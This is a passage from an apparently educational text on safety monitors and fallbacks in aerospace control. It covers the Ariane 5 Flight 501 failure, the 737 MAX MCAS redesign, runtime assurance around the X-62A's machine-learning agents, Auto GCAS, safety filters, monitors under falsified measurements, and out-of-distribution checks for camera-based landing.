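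The alignment program was still running because of another Ariane 4 requirement. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, a normal realignment would take at least 45 minutes, and the rocket might miss a short launch window. The engineers therefore let the program run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Ariane 4 used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it because its launch sequence was different, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. On Ariane 5, flight mode began three seconds before the ignition command, so the program would have stopped 47 seconds after that command, about ten seconds after it caused the shutdown.

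A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have exposed the fault. The project team originally planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight. In 1992 it decided to use software models of them instead, partly because it considered the units fully qualified already.

### A shutdown without a safe state

The shutdown rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, such as a failed chip, because a healthy backup can take over from the faulty unit. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. An insulin pump can stop for two hours with little harm, but a rocket in flight must steer continuously and has no safe state without attitude data, so the rule depended on the backup being healthy. A unit that shut down could not restart, because recalculating the rocket's attitude after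 a shutdown is too difficult.

Whether the design was fail-safe depends on what counts as the system, as with the two steering motors that Stolte and colleagues describe. Shutting down one inertial unit was safe as long as the other worked, but shutting down both led to the loss of the rocket.

The backup could not help because it had the same design fault. Chips in different units fail at different times, so a backup greatly reduces the risk from hardware failure. A programming error, however, is present in every copy of the software and takes effect whenever the same conditions arise. Both Ariane units measured the same motion with the same software, so a value that stopped one was almost certain to stop the other. This was a common-cause failure, like that of a controller and monitor that share a thermometer, except that the two units shared a design rather than a component. A third identical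 unit would not have helped. A backup of a different design, like the one on the X-62A test aircraft, gives some protection against such faults.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best effort data", meaning that a unit that detects an internal error should keep sending its best estimate of the rocket's attitude. The Board also recommended confining exceptions to the task in which they occur, where technically feasible. On Flight 501, that would have stopped the useless alignment program and left the attitude calculation running.

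If a gyroscope breaks, its unit's best-effort data may be wrong and steer the rocket off course, just as the diagnostic data did. Marking doubtful data can reduce this risk, because the main computer can then prefer the other unit and use the doubtful data only when it has nothing better. Whether poor data are better than none depends on the fallback. An insulin pump without reliable readings can return to a preset rate. Ariane 5 had no such option, so even a rough estimate would have been better than none.

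The Board also addressed the causes of the false trip. It recommended switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and running no software in flight that the flight does not need. It asked the project to verify the range of every variable in the flight software and to identify the implicit assumptions behind those ranges. It also said engineers should assume software is faulty until the best current methods demonstrate that it is correct, whereas the prevailing view was that software is correct until shown to be at fault.

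### MCAS and its single sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they sit higher and further forward. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), this makes the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. At a high angle of attack, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then has to pull harder on the column, as the regulations require. MCAS works only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted.

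Pilots control the aircraft's pitch in two ways. The column moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces on the stabiliser. Switches on the control wheel trim the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser itself. If the stabiliser tilts too far, the elevators alone can't counter it.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS used only one on any flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, concludes that a repair company had most likely miscalibrated the left sensor. At one point the left sensor showed 18° and the right one −3°. A range check on the left sensor alone could have let the 18° reading through, because that angle is possible in flight, but comparing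 the two sensors would have revealed the fault.

All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS, killing 157.

### How the limit grew and lost its effect

MCAS had an output limit, which the original design set at 0.6° of stabiliser movement per activation. Flight tests then showed that it needed more movement at low speed, and in 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°. The stabiliser could travel only 4.2° nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could move it to full nose-down, as KNKT points out.

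The limit applied to each activation separately. When a pilot used the trim switches, MCAS reset. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again and could move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5°. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully reverse each movement.

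Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser down by *d* and the pilot moves it back by *r*. After *n* cycles, the remaining displacement is

*n*(*d* − *r*).

If the pilot fully reverses each movement, the net movement per cycle is zero. If *d* is 2.5° and *r* is 1.5°, the stabiliser moves 1° further nose-down in each cycle. If it starts 4.2° from the stop, it has 2.2° left after two cycles and reaches the stop during the third activation.

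On the Lion Air flight, the captain countered more than twenty activations in a little over five minutes and then asked the first officer to take over. The flight recorder measured the stabiliser's position in units of one degree, with 0 as fully nose-down. At 23:31:00 UTC it stood at 5.4. The next 47 seconds went as follows:

| Seconds after 23:31:00 | Trim command | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
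| 0 | Automatic, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 8 | First officer, nose up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 15 | Automatic, nose down for about 3 seconds, then first officer, nose up for 1 second | 2.9 |
| 19 | First officer, nose up for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 27 | Automatic, nose down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 36 | First officer, nose up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 43 | Automatic, nose down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

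Each automatic command stayed within the 2.5° limit, but together the commands moved the stabiliser down by 5.1°, even after the first officer's corrections. By then he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force. The regulations allow at most 75 pounds for short periods with both hands.

As with repeated insulin doses, a limit on each command is enough only if something else limits their total.

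### Relying on the pilots

An older protection on the 737 might have stopped MCAS. Normally, pulling back on the column interrupts any electric trim that pushes the nose down. But MCAS is meant to push the nose down while the pilot is pulling, so Boeing disabled this protection during MCAS activations. As a result, pulling back, the pilots' most natural reaction, no longer stopped the stabiliser.

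The remaining safeguard was a pair of switches that cut power to the trim motor, but the crew had to recognise the problem to use them. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. The accident crew never used the switches. The crew of the previous flight, on the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, used them only after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations, according to KNKT, and then continued safely to Jakarta.

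The false sensor reading had other effects that made the problem harder to recognise. It set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, and it made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing had not included these effects in its simulator tests of unwanted MCAS activation. It had also left MCAS out of the flight crew manual, reasoning that the function worked in the background and required no new procedure.

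After the first crash, the FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures, because the crew of the previous flight had done so. On 7 November 2018 it ordered crews to use a revised procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement, as an interim measure while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later. One crew's recovery had not shown that most crews would work out what to do in time. For the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure.

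### Three safeguards in the redesign

The redesigned software compares the readings of the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a specified time. Boeing chose 5.5° to allow for sensor tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The readings on the Lion Air flight differed by almost four times as much, so the new software would have disabled MCAS soon after the flaps retracted.

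With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but not which reading is wrong. It can still respond safely because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The FAA describes extensive tests of the aircraft's behaviour near a stall with MCAS on and off. Without it, the column feels lighter in a few manoeuvres that airliners rarely make. A false trip therefore does little harm, and a latched shutdown is reasonable here, whereas it was disastrous on Ariane 5.

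When the sensors agree to within 5.5°, the software takes the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the previous result and the left reading are both 3°, while the right reading jumps between 1° and 6°. The middle value stays at 3°, so the unstable sensor has no effect.

The comparison can't detect an error when both sensors are wrong by the same amount. It also stops working when the electronics detect that one sensor has failed, for example because of a broken wire, and MCAS then continues to operate on the remaining sensor. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one happened, the other safeguards would have to limit its effect.

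One of these allows only a single activation each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. The stabiliser can move by at most 2.5° in total during that event. Using the trim switches now pauses MCAS but does not reset this limit. MCAS can activate again only after the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold. A sensor stuck at a high reading can therefore cause at most one activation. If it is already stuck when the flaps retract, it causes none, because the reading must change from low to high after that point to trigger MCAS.

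A sensor that swings above and below the threshold could still trigger one activation after another. For this reason the redesign also includes a cap on the total movement. The software records the stabiliser's position at the first activation and compares it with the current position. If *s*₀ is the recorded position, *s* the current one and *L* the limit, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight when

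*s*₀ − *s* ≥ *L*.

Boeing set *L* so that pilots can keep the aircraft level with the column, without using the trim or cutout switches. The cap applies to the state of the aircraft rather than the size of a command, so it works however many activations contributed to the movement and accounts for the pilots' corrections.

The recorded position resets after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold, so the cap limits only the movement since the last reset. Movements could in principle still accumulate over a longer time, but pilots would have several minutes between them to trim the aircraft.

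Boeing added a separate monitor for faults in the flight control computers. Each of the two computers checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation and blocks them if the two differ for a total of one second. This can catch a damaged chip but not a false sensor reading, because the standby computer calculates from the same data as the active one.

### What the certification rules required

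American rules did not forbid the single sensor. They require greater reliability where a failure would be more severe, and Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". KNKT explains that the rules allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours. For a "hazardous" failure the limit is once in 10 million, and meeting it generally takes two sensors. A hazardous classification would also have required Boeing to analyze in detail how single faults spread through the system.

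The classification depended on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly and on simulator tests whose scope is disputed. Boeing stated that it had evaluated the strongest low-speed activation in a simulator and rated it as minor, but KNKT found that no simulator test had let the stabiliser move by the full 2.5°. KNKT also found that Boeing had not adequately assessed repeated activations. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, an international panel concluded that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification.

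Boeing might not have had to add a sensor on the basis of failure rates alone. KNKT estimated one sensor failure in a million flight hours, which is acceptable for a major failure but not for a hazardous one, but it based this estimate on a single event, the Lion Air accident. Boeing's records for the 737 show 25 stall warnings at or shortly after take-off in more than 240 million flight hours, mostly due to angle-of-attack failures. This is about one in 10 million hours, close to the limit for a hazardous failure. The main benefit of a correct classification would probably have been the analysis it required, rather than its limit on the failure rate.

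The FAA had delegated much of the original certification work to Boeing, but for the redesign it made all the compliance findings itself. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the original certification complied with the regulations. The staff saw two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months as evidence that the regulatory system needed repair.

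## The X-62A test aircraft: flight limits around a learned pilot

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses as a flying simulator. A second flight control system runs alongside the normal one and can make the X-62A handle like a different type of aircraft. Since December 2022 the school has also used it to test machine-learning agents, programs that learned air combat by trial and reward in simulation.

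Nobody could verify these agents in advance, so the aircraft's safety depended on the monitor and backup around them. The X-62A's backup is a conventional recovery system and then a human pilot. Neither shares the agent's design, whereas Ariane 5's backup unit was identical to its primary.

### What happens in a safety trip

A system of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s protects the aircraft. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to a safety pilot in the cockpit. In 2022 the school installed new computers to run machine-learning models but left the trips unchanged.

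The aircraft recovers before the pilot takes over, so the pilot doesn't have to spend the most dangerous seconds working out what went wrong. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" because things still seem to be going badly at first and improve only slowly.

The trip is latched, meaning it stays in effect until it is reset. University of Illinois' *Upcoming F-16 testing featured in Aviation Week* describes this behavior in an earlier experiment on the same aircraft, where the computer would lock out the research controller and return control to the safety pilot.

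Accounts differ on whether the trips are part of the agents. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes them that way and includes rules on collisions and weapons use among them. If that were right, every change to an agent could also change its safeguards. The Air Current's account fits the aircraft's history better, since the trips are more than twenty years older than the agents. The two accounts may describe separate layers. Johns Hopkins APL, a university research laboratory, built the software that connects the agents to the aircraft and implemented training rules and safety protocols as part of that work.

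### The flights of 2022 and 2023

The agents flew in Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) with the Air Force. The X-62A made 21 test flights for it between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. The War Zone adds that the team reprogrammed the agents nearly every day. Verifying a flight control system after each change of that size would normally take far longer than a day, but the school could keep flying because the safety trips stayed the same.

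One of the changes shows why an agent needs external limits. The early simulations rewarded agents for winning, and the agents consistently beat human pilots. But the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent that isn't penalized for overloading the structure in training doesn't learn to avoid it. The team added such rules before the real flights.

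In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that figure is their closing speed, they were just over a second from collision. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said even the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act. A safety pilot could therefore do little about a sudden error at that distance, so the separation had to provide much of the protection.

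The safety pilots did not have to use their disengage switch during the dogfights, whose winner remains classified. Officials also said that the pilots never had to take control from the AI in the earlier flights, and that the agents did not violate the training rules. These are good results, but they don't show how many automatic trips occurred or how close the agents came to causing one. Even an agent that the trips repeatedly stopped could finish the programme without a pilot touching the switch.

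Gray said every test flight was rated "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16. That rating covered the agent, trips and pilot together, not the agent alone. Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. Commercial aviation sets a very high standard for such approval. Hobbs and colleagues cite a rate of one in a billion flight hours for an "extremely improbable" failure. Twenty-one flights provide almost no evidence about a rate that low, so the case for safety has to rest mainly on the monitor and backup.

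### Newer tests

The school has since given the agents harder tasks. In April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept other aircraft. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In a parallel programme, the school put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous vehicle from breaking limits set by its user (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

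AI agents have also moved to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July flights of one fitted with an autonomy kit that leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. The pilot turns AI control on and off with a switch, which the announcement presents as the safeguard. The switch protects the aircraft only if the pilot notices the danger in time, which is easier in a long-range intercept than in a nose-to-nose pass.

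### The Simplex rule

The X-62A's arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, the form of runtime assurance in which the monitor switches completely from the untrusted controller to the verified backup. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) explains that they wanted a safe way to test new, complex controllers on systems where a failure would be dangerous.

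The switching rule depends on a set of states *S*, from which the backup can still keep the system within its limits. A state here means everything relevant about the aircraft's motion, such as its height, speed and attitude. At every step, the monitor predicts the next state *x*⁺ that would follow from the agent's command. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, give the rule in this form:

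- if *x*⁺ is in *S*, send the agent's command;
- otherwise, send the backup's command.

Suppose the aircraft starts in *S*. The monitor passes the agent's command only after checking that the next state is in *S*. Otherwise it applies the backup, which also keeps the aircraft in *S*, because *S* contains only states from which the backup works. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the aircraft never leaves *S*. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent works, so it holds however well or badly the agent performs, and even if an engineer has just rewritten it.

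The monitor must predict that the aircraft is about to leave *S*, because the backup might not be able to recover the aircraft once it has left. The X-62A's trips act as the aircraft approaches a limit, which gives the same protection only if engineers have set each limit where recovery is still possible.

### Finding the recoverable states

For the car braking towards a wall, the formula for the highest safe speed describes *S* completely. An aircraft's motion involves many more variables, so engineers can rarely write down its recoverable states exactly.

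One approach is to calculate a smaller set of recoverable states in advance. Engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that always falls while the backup is in control. If the quantity starts below a certain level, it stays below it, so all the states under that level are recoverable as long as they all satisfy the limits. Nesti and colleagues used this method to protect a pendulum that a neural network balanced upright. The method is conservative because it may leave out many states from which the backup could recover, in which case the monitor trips earlier than necessary.

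Another approach is to check a grid of states, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each of six variables, the grid has

100⁶ = 1,000,000,000,000 points.

A single path through the same space needs only about 100. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, use this difference to check a neural network that has learned to mark out the safe states. Their monitor calculates which states the system could reach in the near future and verifies the network only for those. The calculation must cover the duration of the fail-safe response plus two of the monitor's checking intervals. For a vehicle that takes 3 seconds to stop and a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds, that is 3.2 seconds.

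Many aircraft systems simulate the recovery during flight instead of using a map of safe states. The computer starts from the predicted next state and runs a model of the aircraft under the backup controller for a fixed time. It checks that every point on the simulated path obeys the limits and that the path ends in a state the aircraft can maintain, such as the circular holding pattern suggested by Hobbs and colleagues. If both checks succeed, the predicted next state belongs to *S*.

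Simulation works well when the surroundings change, because a new obstacle changes only the data and engineers do not have to recalculate a large set. But the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends, and the computer checks only a finite number of points, so the path could in principle break a limit between two of them.

### Auto GCAS, a recovery system in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to a human pilot, and the Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery and compares it with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the predicted path touches the buffer, the system rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

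In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. An alarm had already sounded, but it could not help a pilot who was unable to hear it.

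A simplified calculation shows how the system chooses its moment. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30° and 200 metres per second. It takes one second to react and level its wings, during which it loses

200 × sin 30° × 1 = 100 m.

It then pulls up at 5 g. About 1 g of that only offsets gravity, so roughly 4 g bends the path upwards, along an arc with a radius of

200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,019 m.

The height lost while the aircraft turns from a 30° dive to level flight is

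1,019 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m.

The recovery therefore uses about 237 metres, so the trip has to occur above that height, with a margin. At 300 metres per second the figures are 150 and 307 metres, or 457 in total. A fixed minimum height of 237 metres would trip too late for the faster aircraft, and one of 457 metres would interrupt the slower one far too early.

The designers' rule is that a recovery should start less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, which limits the margin. In the 30° dive the aircraft loses 100 metres of height a second, so the margin should be less than 150 metres, and the system should start the recovery between 237 and 387 metres above the ground. The allowances for errors in the map, the height measurement and the aircraft's response all have to fit into those 150 metres.

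Pilots can adjust this compromise. A normal mode has buffers that suit most flights, and a second mode has smaller buffers for deliberate flying at very low level but gives less protection. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, where a sudden pull-up could itself cause a crash, or when the aircraft is too slow to carry out the manoeuvre. It always uses the same simple manoeuvre, which pilots already know from training, and this familiarity helped them trust the system.

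Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because the page is older. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, flying a working aircraft into the ground, which the system is designed to prevent, accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

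The evidence for the 2016 save is unusually strong, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died. But calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes that the system should have prevented and did not. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents, but that figure describes the system's capability and can't be derived from a dozen saves.

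### Changing a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex monitor either passes a command or discards it. Some newer systems use a filter, which makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe. Unlike clamping to a fixed range, a safety filter uses a permitted range that depends on the current state. Ravaioli and colleagues describe the calculation: at each moment, the filter finds the command *u* that minimises

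‖*u* − *u*_agent‖²

among all the commands that satisfy a safety condition. If the agent's own command satisfies it, the filter leaves it alone.

The condition usually comes from a control barrier function, a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter lets *h* decrease, but more slowly as it approaches zero. In the simplest form, the rate of change of *h* must be at least −*kh*, where *k* is a positive number chosen by the designer.

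For example, let *h* be an aircraft's height above a minimum altitude, and let *k* be 0.1 per second. The fastest permitted descent is 0.1*h*. At 300 metres above the minimum, the agent may descend at up to 30 metres per second, but at 20 metres it may descend at only 2. If it commands 25 metres per second throughout, the filter does nothing until the aircraft is 250 metres above the minimum, then gradually slows the descent so that the aircraft approaches the minimum altitude without crossing it.

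Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, a switch would let the same descent continue until about 33 metres above the minimum and then pull up at 5 g. The filter interferes earlier and much more gently. A larger *k* delays the interference but requires a stronger correction. With *k* at 0.5, the filter would not interfere until 50 metres and would then need an upward acceleration five times as great as before. If *k* is too large, the aircraft can't produce the required acceleration and the guarantee fails. The example also ignores the time an aircraft takes to change its rate of descent, so practical filters need extra conditions to account for this delay.

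A filter avoids chatter and lets the agent continue its task near a limit, but it needs more computing power and a model of how each command affects the safe set. It also leaves a possibly faulty agent in partial control. The X-62A's trips remove the agent from control completely, which suits a test whose first priority is to stop a strange controller from flying the aircraft.

Engineers also flew a filter, called Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it succeeded at all 14 test points, including some at which pilots deliberately tried to push the aircraft past its limits. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), had tested a filter in simulation. A neural network flew the simulated X-62A towards another aircraft, and the filter had to make it evade.

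Those attempts make the test more demanding than routine flying. But pilots gave the commands in these experiments, and a learned agent may make errors that a pilot would not think of. There were also only 14 test points. Even if they had been a random sample of the situations a filter might encounter, a filter that failed in 19% of those situations would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of passing every test.

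### What the proof assumes

The proof that an aircraft never leaves *S* holds for a mathematical model, and may not hold for a real aircraft that behaves differently. Suppose a damaged or heavily loaded aircraft in the 30° dive can pull only 4 g. About 3 g is then left to bend its path, and the pull-up loses 182 metres instead of 137. If the aircraft started its recovery at 237 metres, it would hit the ground.

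The standard remedy is to predict the whole range of paths the aircraft might plausibly follow, rather than a single path, and to require that all of them be safe. To allow for the weaker pull-up, the monitor would have to trip 45 metres higher, which uses nearly a third of the 150 metres that the nuisance rule allows. Other aircraft are harder to allow for than the ground, because an opponent in a dogfight can turn towards the X-62A at any moment. A model that covered everything the opponent might do would force the two aircraft to stay much further apart.

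The proof also depends on the backup working whenever the monitor triggers it. The X-62A's final backup is a person, and Auto GCAS also returns control to the pilot. The Air Force plans to use what it has learned for uncrewed combat aircraft, which will have nobody on board to take over. After recovering to level flight, these aircraft will need something like the holding pattern that Hobbs and colleagues suggest, and a decision about what to do before the fuel runs out.

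The backup must also keep working when something disables the agent. Nesti and colleagues ran their neural network and safety functions on one chip but in separate software compartments, each with its own memory and processor time. A crash or cyberattack in the network's compartment should therefore not affect the other. The switch also handles late commands, which are common with neural networks because their running time varies. Using one chip saves weight and power compared with two computers, but a hardware fault in that chip could stop both the agent and its backup.

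### False measurements

The third assumption is that the monitor measures the aircraft's state correctly. If the navigation system wrongly indicated that the aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS might roll it inverted and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the components it relies on and does not act if one of them has failed. This is reasonable with an alert pilot, who loses only the extra protection, but such a failure would have been fatal for the unconscious student in 2016.

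An agent that interprets sensor images can misread an infrared picture and follow the wrong aircraft even while the safety trips measure the X-62A's speed and attitude correctly. Catching this error calls for monitors that check the images themselves.

Engineers can estimate how often random sensor faults will occur and allow for them, but they cannot do this for deliberate interference, because an attacker chooses when and how to falsify a reading. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) analyses this problem in mobile phone networks, where a learned controller manages radio traffic and a monitor can switch to a verified fallback. Many of the monitor's measurements come from customers' phones, which the network operator does not control. Authentication can confirm which phone sent a report but not that the report reflects normal conditions.

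Al-Eryani proves that when measurements have no noise and an attacker controls *q* sources, the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor could still determine the safety-relevant quantity after losing any 2*q* of its sources. In the simplest case, all the sensors measure the same thing. If one of three sensors is wrong, the other two agree, so the monitor can reject the false reading. Two sensors, as on the redesigned 737 MAX, are not enough for this. Handling two false readings takes five sensors.

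When the condition fails, the protection is lost all at once. A safe situation and a dangerous one can then produce exactly the same measurements. A monitor that uses only those measurements cannot tell them apart, no matter how good its model is or how much training data it had. It must either trip in both situations, stopping a safe system, or trip in neither, missing a real danger.

The analysis points to two ways to make the condition easier to meet. The first is for the monitor to reconstruct only as much of the state as it needs to determine whether the system is safe. In the network that Al-Eryani modelled, this alone raised the number of corrupted sources the monitor could tolerate from one to two or three, depending on how the engineers defined an unsafe state. The second, which helps even more, is to use sources that an attacker cannot reach. With three counters inside the base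 station as trusted sources, the tolerable number rose from two to six, all the untrusted sources in the model.

A monitor without enough trusted sources can still be safe if it checks every state that fits its measurements and trips when any of them is dangerous. It then misses no dangerous state, but an attacker can make it trip by making the measurements ambiguous near a limit. In a phone network, the fallback can carry the traffic for as long as the ambiguity lasts, with somewhat worse performance, but an aircraft can't complete a mission if it pulls up every time its instruments can't rule out danger.

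## Camera-based landing: detecting images outside the training range

A camera-based landing system uses a neural network to find the runway in images from an onboard camera, then calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. The system needs no radio equipment at the airport, but the network can be badly wrong even when every input value is within its permitted range.

A digital image usually stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The format allows no other values, so a range check on the pixels passes every image, including one that is completely black or full of fog or glare. Narrower limits would not help, because the same pixel may show bright sky in one frame and dark trees in the next. Engineers therefore check flight conditions, statistics of the whole image, values inside the network, and the network's output instead.

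### Checking the flight conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system. An ODD monitor measures those conditions and rejects an image if the aircraft is outside them. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use such a domain for runway detection. The runway must have its usual painted markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight. The aircraft must also be on the approach path of exactly one runway, which six ranges define:

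| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

These are ordinary range checks, so engineers can verify and certify them much like other safety software. The right limits depend on the system. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), list altitude, lighting, rain, snow, fog and a geofence (a boundary on the map) as possible parameters.

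Measuring the conditions independently is difficult. Checking the ranges in the table requires the aircraft's position, which the landing system calculates from the image. If the monitor used that calculation, one misread image could cause errors in both the system and its monitor, which would be a common-cause failure. Dario and colleagues assume that satellite navigation and motion sensors supply the position instead. But then the monitor stops working when somebody jams the satellite signal, which is when a camera would be most useful. Their data also contained no weather information, so their monitor could not check for clear daylight.

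A written domain may also fail to match the images the network was trained on. The researchers used LARD, a dataset of landing images whose training set has 12,212 synthetic pictures from Google Earth Studio. Only 64% of these were inside the six ranges, and the rest were removed before training. It is more dangerous if the domain permits a kind of runway that is missing from the training images, because the ODD monitor will accept a runway that the network has never learned to recognise.

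### Scoring how unusual an image is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection measures how much an input differs from the training data. Dario and colleagues used a simple version adapted from earlier work at DLR. For every training image, they calculated four properties: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a curve to the distribution of each property and set limits that cut off its extremes, for example the outermost 1%. In operation, the monitor calculates the same four properties for each new image and rejects it if any is outside its limits.

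This is still a range check, but on a summary of the image, and the limits come from data instead of an engineer's knowledge of the hazard. Checking each property separately can miss an unusual combination. The Mahalanobis distance, a common measure of unusualness, takes into account how properties vary together. For two properties with correlation *ρ*, if the image is *x* standard deviations from the average in one and *y* in the other, the squared distance is

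(*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *ρ*²).

Suppose brightness and saturation have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images. An image two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 2, which is unremarkable. An image two standard deviations above average in brightness and two below in saturation has a distance of about 9. Separate limits on brightness and saturation at 2.5 standard deviations would accept both images.

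Such statistics respond to changes in how a scene looks, such as those caused by weather, light or a faulty lens, but are much less sensitive to what the scene contains. For example, a lorry parked on the runway barely changes the average brightness. To detect new content, engineers can train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild the training images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image can be used as the score.

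Every score needs a threshold. The designer can use the training images to estimate how often a given threshold would cause false alarms by rejecting ordinary images, but not how often it would miss unusual ones, because nobody has collected those images.

### Boxes around the network's activations

A neural network processes an image in layers of units called neurons, each of which produces a number called its activation. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling proposed range checks on activations in *Outside the Box* (2020). After training, engineers run the network on the training images again and record the smallest and largest activation of each neuron in one layer. Together these limits form a box with one dimension per neuron. In operation, a monitor raises an alarm if any activation falls outside the box. The check is fast because it needs only two comparisons per neuron, and it doesn't require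 retraining the network.

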